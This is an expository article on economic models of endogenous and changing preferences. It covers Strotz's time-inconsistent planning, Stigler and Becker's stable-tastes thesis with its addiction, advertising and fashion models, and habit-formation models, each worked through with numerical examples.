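# Economic models of endogenous preferences and of agents who choose their own tastes

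## Preferences, utility functions and the ways tastes can change

Most economic theory takes a person's tastes as given and predicts what they will choose. In models of endogenous preferences, tastes depend on other things in the model, such as what the person consumed last year, how their parents raised them, which prices and institutions they live under, or a deliberate effort to acquire a taste. Because what a person does today can then change what they want tomorrow, these models raise the question of which wants should guide them today.

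### Rankings and the numbers that represent them

A preference ranking orders the things a person might choose. Economists usually require it to be complete (of any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options, and the agent in the theory acts to maximize it. For choices among single options, only the order of the numbers matters, so 0, 4 and 9 represent the same ranking as 0, 2 and 3. Economists call a utility function ordinal when only the order of its numbers has meaning.

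Adding up satisfaction over time requires more than a ranking of single evenings. Suppose a steady plan gives 4 tonight and 4 tomorrow, while a lopsided plan gives 9 tonight and nothing tomorrow. The lopsided plan wins by 9 to 8. Replacing every number by its square root keeps the order of single evenings, but the steady plan now wins by 4 to 3. A sum over time is therefore meaningful only if the utility function is cardinal, meaning that only its zero point and unit can be changed. Most models also discount future satisfaction, so that satisfaction k periods away counts for $\beta^k$ of its full value, where the discount factor β lies between 0 and 1. The discount factor can also be written as $\beta = 1/(1+\rho)$, where ρ is the rate of time preference.

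Preferences are exogenous when the economist specifies them at the outset and nothing in the model changes them. *Accounting for Changing Tastes* (Jacobs 2016) surveys economists' reasons for treating preferences this way. Milton Friedman appealed to a division of labour in which psychologists explain wants and economists trace their consequences. Robert Michael and Gary Becker made a more serious argument in 1973. They held that no social science had a well-developed theory of how preferences form, so an economist who let preferences change could explain any observation by saying that tastes had changed.

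Jacobs answers that fixed tastes allow the same trick. Suppose someone buys ice cream in July and winter boots in January at unchanged prices. We can say that the person's tastes changed, or we can include the season in the utility function and say that they stayed the same. If no visible factor explains the change, we can always postulate an invisible one. Whether tastes are stable therefore depends partly on how we choose to describe the behavior. Either description can be tested if it includes a rule for how the taste or the hidden factor changes.

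### One opera-goer, three explanations

A woman spends her free evenings at a folk club, where each evening gives her 6 units of utility. Ten years later she goes to the opera instead. At least three different things could explain the switch.

She may have liked opera all along without knowing it. Suppose she thinks there is a one in five chance that opera would yield her 10 an evening and a four in five chance that it would yield 2. She then expects 3.6 from trying it, which is 2.4 less than the 6 she gets from her usual evening. If she does like it, she gains 4 on every later evening, so the trial brings an expected gain of 0.8 for each of them. If she has one free evening per period indefinitely, opera is worth trying only if $0.8\beta/(1-\beta) > 2.4$, or β > 0.75. A less patient woman with the same tastes and beliefs never goes, so her choices look settled even though she hasn't found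 out whether she likes opera.

Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2025), in *A Theory of Preference Discovery*, generalize this. People in their model have stable tastes that they must learn by consuming, and because sampling has an opportunity cost, they never discover some of them. Learning is less likely for people who are impatient, risk averse, poor or short-lived, and for goods that are rare, expensive or initially unpromising. Choices eventually stabilize, though not necessarily on what the person would like best. The result requires that people cannot learn from a vanishingly small sample, a condition that Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2018) spell out in *Preference Discovery*. If a few bars of music taught someone as much as a whole evening at the opera, she could try opera while giving up almost nothing else.

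In *Preference Discovery*, the same team (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2019) ran an experiment in which 646 people on an online labour platform spent a budget on bread and imaginary fruits over 10 or 20 rounds. Bread was worth 65 points. Each fruit had a fixed value between 50 and 80, but players saw only a noisy guess until they bought a unit. Of the players with 20 rounds, half (50.2%) tried every good, and 86% bought nothing new in the last three rounds. Their guesses about untried fruits ended up about 15 points too low on average, because players tended to buy the fruits they overestimated, which corrected those guesses, and to leave the ones they underestimated untried. In the final round these players earned 95.4% of what they could have. Part of the shortfall arose because players sometimes took a good they knew to be worse than another on offer, as they did in 21% of all choices.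 The software also revealed each fruit's value after one purchase, whereas people need more than one visit to learn how much they like opera.

*Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences* (Pramanik, 2026) defines pure learning by the condition that today's estimate of utility equals the average of the estimates one expects to hold later. The trial evening will move the woman's estimate to 10 or to 2, but the average of those, weighted by her probabilities, is still her current estimate of 3.6. If she can predict that a season of opera will on average raise her enjoyment, something other than learning is involved.

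One candidate is that listening trains the ear. Let S be a stock built up by past evenings at the opera and d the share of it that fades each period, so that

$$S_{t+1} = (1-d)S_t + c_t,$$

where $c_t$ is 1 if she goes and 0 if she stays away. Let an evening at the opera yield 2 + S. With d = 0.2 and regular attendance, opera overtakes the folk club after eight evenings. Her behaviour reverses, and she could have predicted it, yet the rule that assigns utility to each combination of evening and training is the same throughout. Economists call such a stock consumption capital, and George Stigler and Becker made it the centre of their defence of stable tastes. A change of circumstances under a fixed ranking, like the season in the boots example, belongs here too.

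Or her ranking itself may have changed. At thirty she thinks singing among friends is better than opera, even for a listener with a trained ear, but by forty she thinks opera is better for such a listener. Adding S to the utility function does not explain this, because both rankings already take training into account. Economists seem least comfortable with this kind of change. In *For climate economics, preferences can and should be treated as endogenous*, Konc, Mattauch and Stern (2022) observe that when young people become vegetarians, economists readily model new beliefs about meat or a change of habit, but rarely allow that underlying values have changed.

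It is hard to tell from behaviour which of these explanations is right, and Jacobs notes that the person concerned may not be able to tell either. People absorb information without noticing, and someone who likes to think of herself as consistent may attribute a changed choice to new facts when her preferences had changed. Pramanik proves that some patterns of choice fit no model in which tastes evolve independently of behaviour. But the proof concerns one kind of feedback, in which the distribution of tastes that an observer infers from choices affects later tastes, so it is of limited use in the example of the woman and her season ticket.

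### How much of the change she intends

Changes in taste differ not only in how they happen but also in how far the person intended them. Suppose the woman takes a job as an usher at the opera house because it pays well. If it never occurs to her that she will hear forty performances a year, her new taste for opera is an unforeseen side effect. She may instead foresee the change and count it among the job's advantages or drawbacks, while still taking the job for the money. Or she may not need the money and take the job in order to become someone who loves opera.

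Any of these degrees of intention can go with any of the explanations above. People try unfamiliar food just to find out whether they like it, and their values shift in ways they never planned. The degree of intention matters for the theory because an unforeseen change plays no part in the decision that causes it. An agent who foresees the change has to value it, and she needs a utility function to do so.

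### Plans that later selves abandon

Foresight brings a further difficulty, since the person who makes a plan and the person who has to carry it out may disagree. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed that this can happen even when enjoyment of each good stays the same and nothing changes except the date. In discrete form, his planner at date τ maximizes

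$$U_\tau = \sum_{t \ge \tau} w(t-\tau)\,u(c_t, t),$$

where u is the utility of consumption at date t and w is a weight that depends on how far away that date is. The distinction between distance and date is essential. A man may care more about champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, and that reason is as good in March as in August. If he cares more because the day is near, the weight grows as the day approaches.

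A plan is time-consistent if an agent who learns nothing new will later want to carry it out. Strotz proved that in his setting, plans are time-consistent in general only when each further period of delay shrinks the weight by the same proportion, so that $w(k) = \beta^k$. Then the relative importance of any two future dates stays the same as they come closer.

Suppose the opera-goer's weights are 1 for today, 0.5 for tomorrow and 0.45 for the day after. On Monday she considers spending Tuesday evening studying a score, which would lower her utility by 5 that evening and raise her utility from Wednesday's performance by 8. The plan is then worth −2.5 + 3.6 = 1.1, so she resolves to do it. On Tuesday it is worth −5 + 4 = −1, so she drops it. With a constant discount factor β of 0.7, she would favour studying on both days.

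Now suppose the score costs her 0.5 on Monday. A naive planner, who does not foresee her change of mind, buys it and leaves it unopened. A sophisticated planner foresees the change. If she cannot bind herself, she chooses the best plan she will actually follow, which Strotz called consistent planning. That plan does not include studying, so she does not buy the score. If she can bind herself, say by leaving a friend a deposit that she forfeits unless she studies, she buys the score and uses it, as long as the deposit is worth more than 1 to her on Tuesday. Strotz saw such precommitment in Christmas savings clubs with poor returns and in his own choice to have a nine-month salary paid over twelve. He was puzzled that people do not precommit more, and attributed this to uncertainty about future tastes and opportunities, which makes it valuable to keep options open.

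Strotz argued that a sophisticated planner who cannot bind herself will behave as if she discounted at a constant rate, equal to the rate at which her true discount weights are currently falling. Tyson (2007) recounts in *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner* that Robert Pollak found this solution defective in 1968, and that economists went on to treat a person's successive selves as players in a game. The labels "naive" and "sophisticated" apparently come from Pollak. He also showed that naive and sophisticated planners save the same amount when utility is logarithmic, so an observer cannot always tell them apart.

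People can break a plan without having inconsistent preferences, because they may learn something between planning and acting. Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, study experiments in which people choose in advance and then again after receiving new information. When each person's preferences have a single peak, such data refute time consistency only if the later ranking of some pair of options is always the reverse of the earlier one. Someone who books opera tickets every month and gives away four in ten may have been too tired to go those four times. Data on how much people would pay for each option can provide a stronger test of time consistency.

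Strotz briefly states a generalization that is the most useful part of his paper for studying changing tastes. With constant discounting, plans remain consistent however the function u depends on past consumption, provided that u does not also depend on the date of planning. So the woman whose ear improves with training can foresee how her taste will change, plan for it and never want to deviate from the plan. A change in her ranking violates this condition, because what she maximizes then depends on when she plans.

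Strotz encountered this distinction when he wrote about upbringing. He supposed that some children acquire a new discount function through training and feel no conflict afterwards. Others, he thought, only learn to act as if they had one, and their original discount function still shows in "splurges, binges, and extravagances".

### Four standpoints for judging a change

The woman in the earlier case might foresee that her ranking will change. Her present utility function assigns 4 to a year of opera and 6 to a year at the folk club. If she buys a season ticket, she will acquire a different function that assigns 9 to opera and 3 to the club. Whether she should buy it depends on the judging standpoint, meaning the utility function used to evaluate the change.

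Judged by her present utility function, she should not leave the club, but judged by the one she would have after leaving, she should. If she stays, she will keep her present function and be glad next year that she stayed. She would approve of either choice afterwards, so consulting her future self cannot help her decide until she specifies which future self she means.

She might take a weighted average of the two functions, with weight λ on her present one and 1 − λ on the later one. Opera then scores 4λ + 9(1 − λ) and the club 6λ + 3(1 − λ), so she should buy the ticket if λ is below 0.75. But this adds numbers from two different functions, and neither ranking determines how a unit of one compares with a unit of the other. Doubling every value of the later function would not change what that later self would choose, but it would raise the threshold to about 0.86, so at λ = 0.8 she should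 choose the opera instead of the club.

The remaining standpoint is a fixed metapreference, an underlying ranking from which her changing tastes for particular goods derive. (A preference over preferences, by contrast, ranks the tastes themselves, as when someone wishes to want less tobacco.) Perhaps she has always cared about absorption in music and about company. On that scale, a year at the club gives her 8, a first year of opera with an untrained ear gives 3, and every later year of opera gives 10. She loses 5 at once and gains 2 a year afterwards, so the ticket is worth buying if her yearly β is above 5/7. With β at 0.9 and λ at 0.8, the ticket is worth buying according to her metapreference and her later function, but not according to her present function or the original mixture. Adopting the metapreference, however, redescribes the case as a change in her stock of listening experience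 rather than in her ranking, and a critic can ask what evidence there is for the underlying ranking.

Strotz ran into the same problem in a case where only the date changes. He called a person over time "an infinity of individuals" and compared them to brothers who take turns running a family estate, each with his own favourites. He doubted that the ethical question had an answer. In practice, he suggested trusting a person to divide resources between two future dates as long as neither is close, since Mr. Smith in 1956 can weigh 1960 against 1970 without temptation. This works because only nearness distorts Mr. Smith's view. It would not help the opera-goer, whose two utility functions would conflict just as much if she decided five years ahead.

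## Stable tastes and accumulated capital: Stigler and Becker

An opera-goer with a trained ear chooses differently from a beginner even if the two have the same preferences. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, tried to explain nearly every apparent change of taste in this way. Their title is the old maxim that there is no disputing about tastes. They wrote that nobody argues over tastes for the same reason that nobody argues over the Rocky Mountains, since both will be there next year and are the same for everyone. Most people instead take the maxim as advice to stop arguing once a disagreement comes down to what each side likes.

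They did not claim to be able to prove this. Anyone can quickly list facts that fixed tastes don't yet explain, and they began the list themselves with inflation and the rarity of polygynous families. They proposed comparing the results of the two approaches. An economist who lets tastes vary stops work on reaching a difference in taste and leaves the rest to psychologists, while one who holds tastes fixed has to keep looking, "often long and frustratingly", for a difference in prices or incomes. If that search turns up more, economists should treat tastes as stable and similar across people, which is a weaker claim than the remark about the mountains. By this standard of analytical productivity, the assumption of fixed tastes has to be reconciled with addiction, custom, advertising and fashion, the four kinds of behaviour they examined, and also has to yield predictions that "tastes changed"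 does not.

### Households as producers

Ordinary demand theory attaches utility to the things people buy, but people usually want goods for some further purpose. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, someone's preference between a batch of wood and a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants warmth, a shelter or a sculpture. Stigler and Becker therefore attach utility to "commodities", which households produce from their purchases, time and skills. A commodity has no market price, since nobody sells it, but it has a shadow price, the full cost to the household of making one more unit. Two neighbours who pay the same for a concert ticket face different shadow prices for enjoying music if only one of them can follow a fugue.

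With two commodities, music appreciation M and everything else Z, the model is

$$U = U(M, Z), \qquad M = M(h, S),$$

where h is the time a person gives to music and S is her music capital, the stock of training that past listening has left her. More time and more capital both raise M, and capital also makes each further hour more productive. The stock in turn depends on earlier appreciation and on education E:

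$$S_t = f(M_{t-1}, M_{t-2}, \dots, E_t).$$

The household divides its resources so that the last unit of each commodity gives utility in proportion to its shadow price, π:

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial M}{\partial U/\partial Z} = \frac{\pi_M}{\pi_Z}, \qquad \pi_M = \frac{w}{\partial M/\partial h} - V.$$

Here w is the value of an hour, so the first term of $\pi_M$ is the value of the time that one more unit of appreciation takes. V is the value of the time that today's listening will save later by adding to S.

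In the earlier example, the opera-goer's evening yields 2 + S units of appreciation, and a fifth of her training, S, fades each period. If an evening costs her 30 in time and tickets, she pays 15 per unit on the first evening. After eight evenings in a row, S is about 4.2 and a unit costs her 4.9. The cost never drops below 4.3, because S levels off at 5.

These figures leave out V, which can be large. Her first evening adds 1 to the yield of the next, 0.8 to the one after that, and so on. If she keeps going and her discount factor β is 0.9, those additions are worth about 3.2 units to her now, more than the 2 she gets from the evening itself. They would be worth little to an old woman with few evenings left. In the model, young people therefore spend more time on music than their present enjoyment would justify, and music capital may run down late in life, when keeping up a large stock takes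 a lot of time and there are few years left to benefit.

Alfred Marshall had noticed long before that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become, and he treated this as a change in the man. Stigler and Becker accept the observation but argue that the man listens more because the effective price of appreciation has fallen for him, just as he might eat more strawberries in June, when they are cheaper. They use this to explain why educated people consume more "good" music, if education makes exposure build capital faster (by good music they mean music that educated people like).

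The two descriptions are closer than they look. Substituting the production function into the utility function gives

$$U(M(h,S), Z) = u(h, S, Z).$$

For any given S, u ranks combinations of listening time and other things, and that ranking changes as S grows. Someone who saw only how the woman spends her evenings would say that her tastes had changed. U is the fixed metapreference behind the ranking, and U and her capital at any date together determine her taste for opera at that date.

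### Why inelastic demand makes an addict

Stigler and Becker call a commodity beneficially addictive if consuming it raises later capital, so that $\partial S_t/\partial M_{t-v}$ is positive for every past period v. It is harmfully addictive if the effect is negative. They use "harmful" only in this technical sense and say it does not imply harm to other people or a mistake by the consumer. For a harmful commodity, the future effect V adds to the shadow price because consumption today makes later production more expensive.

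Their example is "euphoria", which a person produces from heroin. Suppose a dose yields y units of euphoria and costs p, so that x doses give $H = yx$ and, leaving V aside, a unit of euphoria costs p/y. Let demand for euphoria have a constant elasticity ε, which is the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by one per cent. In suitable units,

$$H = \left(\frac{p}{y}\right)^{-\varepsilon}, \qquad x = \frac{H}{y} = p^{-\varepsilon}\,y^{\varepsilon-1}.$$

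If p and y both start at 1, the user takes one dose and gets one unit of euphoria. When past use halves the yield of a dose, the shadow price of euphoria doubles. If his elasticity of demand for euphoria is 0.5, he cuts his euphoria to about 0.71 units but needs about 1.41 doses to get it. If the elasticity is 2, his euphoria falls to 0.25 units and his dose to 0.5. For music, the yield rises with exposure, so the input rises if demand is elastic and falls if it is inelastic.

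| Effect of past use on yield | Elasticity of demand | Amount of the commodity | Amount of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves it (euphoria from heroin) | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Halves it (euphoria from heroin) | 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Doubles it (appreciation from listening) | 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Doubles it (appreciation from listening) | 2 | 4.00 | 2.00 |

If addiction means that use grows with exposure, only the first and last rows describe addicts. In Stigler and Becker's model, insensitivity to price leads to addiction, the reverse of the usual explanation. A person whose demand for euphoria barely responds to its cost takes more of a drug as its effect weakens. That elasticity is part of the fixed function U, so it exists before the first dose. Listening to music becomes addictive in the same sense when demand is elastic enough for hours to grow even though each hour yields more.

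The account explains tolerance well, since the user takes more and enjoys it less. It explains craving much less well, because nothing in it makes past euphoria increase the desire for more. Becker and Kevin Murphy added such an effect in their 1988 model of rational addiction. The account also assumes a good deal of foresight. Once the future effect V is included in the price again, heroin is more expensive than it looks even for a first-time user, and some people may abstain only because they foresee the consequences. By the same logic, which depends entirely on accurate foresight, someone who foresees everything and still takes heroin is better off than if somebody had stopped him, and would be better off still if a treatment such as methadone reduced the damage.

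The formula for x also gives the predicted response to a tax. If a tax permanently raises the price of a dose by 10% and the elasticity is 0.5, the user buys about 5% fewer doses and spends 5% more. With an elasticity of 2, he buys 17% fewer and spends 9% less. Since users increase their intake of a harmful good only if demand is inelastic, Stigler and Becker predicted that excise taxes and the imprisonment of dealers would mostly increase spending by people addicted to harmful goods, but would mostly reduce consumption when the addiction is beneficial.

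This is a real test only if an economist separately measures the effect of past use on yield, the elasticity of demand and the growth of use, because in the model any two of them determine the third. Stigler and Becker suggest using the elasticity to tell whether an addiction is harmful or beneficial when this is unclear, but an economist who does so has nothing left to check the model against. However, researchers can measure tolerance in a clinic. If users became tolerant to a drug and kept raising their dose, yet cut their purchases by 20% when its price rose permanently by 10%, this simple version of the model would be wrong.

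### Custom, advertising and fashion

John Stuart Mill thought that custom governs much behaviour independently of anyone's calculation of interest. Stigler and Becker answer that calculation is itself costly. Suppose a shopper can search for the cheapest seller at a cost of C, after which she pays p, and that the price she pays creeps up at rate d with every later purchase as her information goes out of date. If she wants to minimize her total cost, the best number of purchases between searches is approximately

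$$r = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{d\,p}}.$$

With a search cost of 8, a price of 4 and d at 1%, she should buy from the same shop 20 times before searching again. This costs her about 4.8 per purchase, against 12 if she searched every time. On the other nineteen visits she seems to act out of habit. She won't respond to a temporary price change elsewhere, but her tastes don't explain her loyalty.

The same reasoning would explain the common observation that the old keep to their customs when a country changes and the young do not. Older people have skills and knowledge suited to the old conditions, and few years left to benefit from learning new ones. On this account, the young need not be more flexible by nature. The explanation can be tested, because it implies that the young should keep to their customs almost as much as the old when everyone expects a change to be brief.

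Advertising is a harder case, since John Kenneth Galbraith and others held that its purpose is to create wants. Stigler and Becker treat an advertisement as an input into the household's production of a commodity such as prestige. Suppose prestige costs 80 a unit wherever people get it, from cars, furs or parties. If a jeweller's advertisements persuade buyers that a brooch yields 1.25 units of prestige rather than 1, he can charge 100 for it, even though their demand for prestige is unchanged. The argument holds whether or not their new belief is true, so the model explains successful deception and useful information in the same way.

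One prediction does contradict the textbook view that perfectly competitive firms gain nothing from advertising. Here the jeweller gains from it even though he faces perfect competition in prestige. He gains more than a seller with some monopoly power, because a monopolist who persuades buyers that they are getting more of his commodity also lowers the price they will pay for each unit. But Stigler and Becker concede in a footnote that this holds only if competitive firms can differentiate their products as easily as monopolists can. If they can't, the prediction may reverse.

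Finally, fashion produces social distinction, which is the sum of a person's own efforts and what her social surroundings contribute. When others buy the new style, her surroundings contribute less, and she has to spend more to keep the same level of distinction. Stigler and Becker conclude that people in rich countries will give more attention to fashion than people in poor ones, even if their tastes are the same.

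Becker (1996), in *Accounting for Tastes*, brought these cases together under two stocks. Personal capital comes from a person's own past experiences, and social capital from the influence of other people. In the notation used so far, his extended utility function has the form

$$u_t = u(c_t, S_t, N_t),$$

where $c_t$ is what she consumes, $S_t$ her personal capital and $N_t$ her social capital. The function u stays the same, while the ranking of goods it implies differs from year to year and from person to person. Two people with the same u can want quite different things if one grew up among musicians. The change from 1977 is partly one of presentation, since u(h, S, Z) already had a stock in it. But Becker now offers openly to account for tastes in the everyday sense, and reserves stability for the extended function. Becker's posthumous collection *The Economic Approach* includes a draft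 from 1992 on how preferences form within families and one from 2001 on "rational indoctrination", so he evidently did not regard the formation of tastes as somebody else's subject.

### Can a change of taste always become a change of capital?

Any change in tastes can be described as a change in capital under a fixed utility function. Suppose a person's utility function is $U_1$ this year, $U_2$ next year and so on, changing in any way at all. Define $u(c, k) = U_k(c)$, where k is the number of the year, and call k a kind of capital. The function u never changes, so someone who prefers chocolate ice cream one year and vanilla the next has stable tastes, as does someone who switches between them at random. If k instead stands for a person's name, everyone has the same tastes. A polemical commentary in Mises Daily, a libertarian outlet, accuses Stigler and Becker of defining changes in taste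 "out of existence". The accusation would be correct if their thesis were only that some fixed function exists.

Stigler and Becker call their own hypothesis trivial, in that it merely tells economists to apply standard economic logic as widely as possible. But they also think it is demanding, because they allow themselves to explain behaviour only by changes in prices and incomes, and those explanations must fit the law of demand, which says that people should use less of something when its price rises. Adding a stock of capital that merely counts the years would put no limits on behaviour, but if the stock grows by a known rule when a person listens to music, and she can build it up at a cost, economists can use it to predict who will listen, at what age, and how they will respond to a tax.

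The answer works, but the predictions come from the rule by which capital grows and from the assumption of foresight, and the stability of U contributes very little. Three hypothetical opera-goers illustrate this. The same function u(h, S, Z) describes what each of them enjoys at any moment. The first behaves as the model prescribes. The second's liking for opera really does change as she listens, but she never foresees it. News that the opera house will close next year should make the first woman go less often now, since her training has lost most of its future value, but it should not change the second woman's habits. An economist can observe that difference. The third woman's liking also really changes, but she foresees this, judges each year by the tastes she will have in that year and adds up the results. She maximizes the same sum as the first woman, so she makes exactly the same choices.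 Evidence from behaviour can therefore show whether people look ahead, but not whether what grows is a skill or a taste.

Cases where the law of demand seems to fail are harder for the thesis to explain. Grüne-Yanoff's (2025) review *David M. Kreps, Arguing About Tastes* describes the economist Samuel Bowles's work on "crowding out". A small fine can turn an ethical obligation into a market exchange, so that people stop behaving responsibly even though it has become more expensive not to. A defender of fixed tastes can reply that the fine destroyed some of the capital that people used to produce satisfaction from behaving decently. This reply preserves the law of demand by assuming a stock of capital that nobody has measured, and the same defender would have said that the stock was intact if the fine had worked as intended.

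According to Grüne-Yanoff, Kreps rejects Becker's approach mainly because it relies on these unobservable variables. Grüne-Yanoff doubts that Kreps escapes the problem himself. Kreps praises identity economics, in which a person's utility from a situation x depends on the identity i that she takes herself to have at the time. This utility, u(x; i), is also a fixed function with an extra argument, and an identity is no easier to observe than music capital. Jacobs, who counts human capital among such hidden factors, adds that no one can test whether people's preferences are stable without assuming that they choose rationally, or test whether they choose rationally without assuming that their preferences are stable.

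Bradley (2009), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, compares three accounts of how the preferences of someone who maximizes expected utility can change. In the first, she only receives new information, as when the opera-goer hears that the tenor is ill and decides to stay at home. In the second, her underlying beliefs may shift too. For example, overhearing a rehearsal might make her more confident that she would enjoy the piece, even though she could not name any fact she had learned. Her fundamental desires stay fixed in both accounts, as Becker's thesis requires, and only the third allows them to change as well. Choices alone will rarely reveal which account applies because, as Grüne-Yanoff points out, infinitely many combinations of beliefs and desires fit any choice. In earlier work, Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, also criticized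 Bradley's Bayesian model of preference revision as unrealistic and as neglecting an important mechanism of change.

Experiments have so far done little to settle the matter. Dasgupta and colleagues (2014), in a study also titled *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, used a randomized intervention to change some participants' opportunities. They tested whether this affected attitudes to risk, willingness to compete and confidence, which they measured over time. Participants differed considerably at any one time. The results for risk and competition were consistent with preferences that depend on a person's circumstances in a stable way, while confidence seemed to depend on past experience.

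Someone who believes that tastes are alike can attribute the differences between people to differences in capital, so those differences need not count against the claim. Personal capital consists of past experience, so the result on confidence need not contradict Becker either. An experiment would count against the extended utility function only if the researchers had specified and measured a stock in advance and predicted how much it should change behaviour. Stigler and Becker said that they would welcome an explanation, from any discipline, of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart.

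### What such an agent can change about itself

A person in this model has a lot of control over what she will want. She can take up opera in order to become someone who loves it, or stay away from heroin because of what it would do to her later pleasures. Formally, she chooses her consumption over time to maximize

$$\sum_{t} \beta^t\, u(c_t, S_t, N_t),$$

knowing how her choices will change the stocks. She treats a future taste as she would treat a future ability to drive, as something worth having if it yields enough to repay the cost. The function u itself is not among the things she chooses.

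Because tastes are stable in this model, there is no need to choose between the standpoints of the opera-goer's present and future selves. If she seems to have two conflicting rankings, an economist who follows Stigler and Becker will say that the description of her case has left out a stock of capital, and that both selves will accept the same answer once it is included. She may later regret a bad forecast or bad luck, but she cannot regret having become the wrong sort of person by the standard of new tastes, because her tastes have not changed.

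Stigler and Becker would have gone further than Strotz, who required only that people discount the future at a constant rate if they are to keep to their plans. A footnote in the 1977 paper states that stable preferences, consistently applied, rule out time preference altogether and imply a discount rate of zero. They used a positive rate in the music model only for simplicity. On this view, a person could not even set out to become more patient, because she would have no impatience to reduce.

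The model has no place for someone who wants different ultimate ends. Emmett (2006) reversed the maxim in his title, *De gustibus est disputandum* (tastes are a matter for dispute), and replied to the 1977 paper in the style of Frank Knight, Stigler's teacher at Chicago. Knight had argued in the 1920s that people want better wants as well as the satisfaction of the wants they already have. An agent with a fixed u can pursue better wants in one sense, by acquiring a trained ear or avoiding a drug habit. But it has no reason to look for a better u, because its own u is the only standard by which it could judge another.

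## Habit formation

Stigler and Becker's account of addiction did not explain craving. In habit models, past consumption does increase the desire for more, in ordinary spending as well as in drug use. People in these models judge their consumption against what they are used to, so a higher standard of living gradually becomes normal and returning to the old one is painful.

### Consumption felt against a habit

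The most common version subtracts the habit from consumption:

$$u_t = u(c_t - \gamma h_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = (1-d)\,h_t + d\,c_t.$$

Here c is consumption, h is the habit stock (not hours, as in the music model), γ is the strength of the habit, between 0 and 1, and d is the speed at which the habit follows consumption. Each extra unit of net consumption, c − γh, adds less utility than the one before. The habit stock is the stock S of earlier examples multiplied by d, which turns a sum of past consumption into a weighted average. Someone who always consumes 100 therefore ends up with a habit stock of 100.

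Let γ be 0.5 and d be 1, so that the habit equals last year's consumption. A woman who has long consumed 100 a year has net consumption of 50. She then raises her consumption to 110 permanently. Her net consumption is 110 − 50 = 60 in the first year, but by the second year she is used to 110 and it settles at 55, half of the initial gain. To stay at 60, she would have to consume 115 in the second year, 117.5 in the third, and eventually almost 120. If she instead goes back to 100 once she is used to 110, her net consumption falls to 45 for a year and then recovers to 50. A slower habit only delays these adjustments. With d at 0.2, net consumption falls from 60 to 59, then to 58.2, and gradually approaches 55.

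A stronger habit lowers a consumer's utility and makes her want more. If her utility is the logarithm of net consumption (her consumption minus half the level she is used to) and she consumes 100, one more unit adds about 1/50 to her utility when she is used to 100 and about 1/45 when she is used to 110.

Economists call a habit internal if it comes from a person's own past consumption and external if it comes from other people's. If an external habit equals half the neighbours' average consumption, a woman who consumes 110 while her neighbours consume 100 has 60 left after subtracting the habit. She keeps that 60 for as long as they stay at 100, but falls to 55 when they all move up to 110. A neighbour who stayed at 100 would fall from 50 to 45. No individual has a reason to spend less to keep the average down, since one person's spending hardly moves it, although everyone's spending together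 does.

### Consumers who ignore their habits and a planner who foresees them

With an internal habit, the gain the woman expects from the permanent rise depends on how far she foresees her habit growing. Suppose her β is 0.9 and a unit of net consumption is always worth the same to her. If she assumes her habit will stay fixed, she expects a gain of 10 every year, for a discounted total of 100. If she foresees the habit's growth, she expects 10 in the first year and 5 in each later year, for a discounted total of 55.

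Pollak (1970), in *Habit Formation and Dynamic Demand Functions*, worked with consumers of the first kind. Each period they spend their budget in the way that suits their current habits, and they ignore the habits they are forming. Suppose such a consumer has 100 a year to divide between restaurant meals x and everything else z, both at a price of 1, and that her utility is

$$\ln(x_t - 0.5\,x_{t-1}) + \ln z_t.$$

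She first buys the meals that her habit makes her feel she needs and then splits the remaining money equally. With no habit, she buys 50 meals. The next year she buys 62.5, and the number climbs towards 66.7. If the price then doubles, she cuts back to 41.7 in the first year and eventually to 33.3. A tax on a habit-forming good therefore reduces demand more in the long run than at first, even though the consumer in this model doesn't look ahead.

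In the long run, this consumer behaves exactly like someone with no habits who likes to spend two thirds of her budget on meals. Carl Christian von Weizsäcker hoped to use the utility function of that habit-free person, the "long-run utility function", to judge welfare when tastes change. But Pollak showed in *Habit formation and long-run utility functions* that such a function does not always exist, giving a counterexample to von Weizsäcker's conjecture.

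Harl Ryder and Geoffrey Heal (1973) instead studied a planner who chooses an economy's whole path of consumption and investment, knowing how each year's consumption will affect the habit. Such a planner prefers to start with low consumption and let it rise. Ryder and Heal also worked out when consuming more now makes it optimal to consume more soon afterwards, a property they called adjacent complementarity.

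Starting with low consumption is best only if the initial habit is modest. Someone who begins life used to a standard of living she cannot afford has to break the habit. *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2003) shows that if she has foresight, she will do this at the start, when the habit is weakest and she has the most years left to benefit. Her consumption rises in every period after it reaches her habit.

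### When a foresighted agent wants the habit

The general rule covers good and bad habits alike. Let utility be u(c, S), where the stock S grows and fades as the opera-goer's training did, and write $u_c$ and $u_S$ for the utility of a little more consumption and a little more stock. A unit added to the stock affects utility in every later period, but a share d of it fades each time. Its total value is therefore

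$$q_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} \left[\beta(1-d)\right]^k u_S(c_{t+k}, S_{t+k}).$$

An extra unit of consumption today is worth $u_c + \beta q_{t+1}$ to an agent who foresees all this, while a myopic agent counts only $u_c$.

If q is negative, a foresighted agent consumes less at first than she would if she ignored the habit. In the subtractive model q is always negative, because a larger habit lowers utility at any level of consumption. With γ at 0.5, d at 1 and β at 0.9, and with steady consumption, the later loss of utility from consuming more offsets 45% of the immediate gain.

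If q is positive, she may do something unpleasant in order to acquire the habit. Washing one's hands with soap is an example. Hussam, Rabbani and colleagues (2022), in *Rational Habit Formation*, studied it in rural India, and the model in an earlier version of their paper can be written as

$$u_t = b\,S_t + (\sigma S_t - x)\,w_t,$$

where $w_t$ is 1 if a person washes and 0 if she does not. Washing costs her x in effort. Each unit of stock brings a health benefit b whether or not she washes today, and it makes washing easier by σ if she does.

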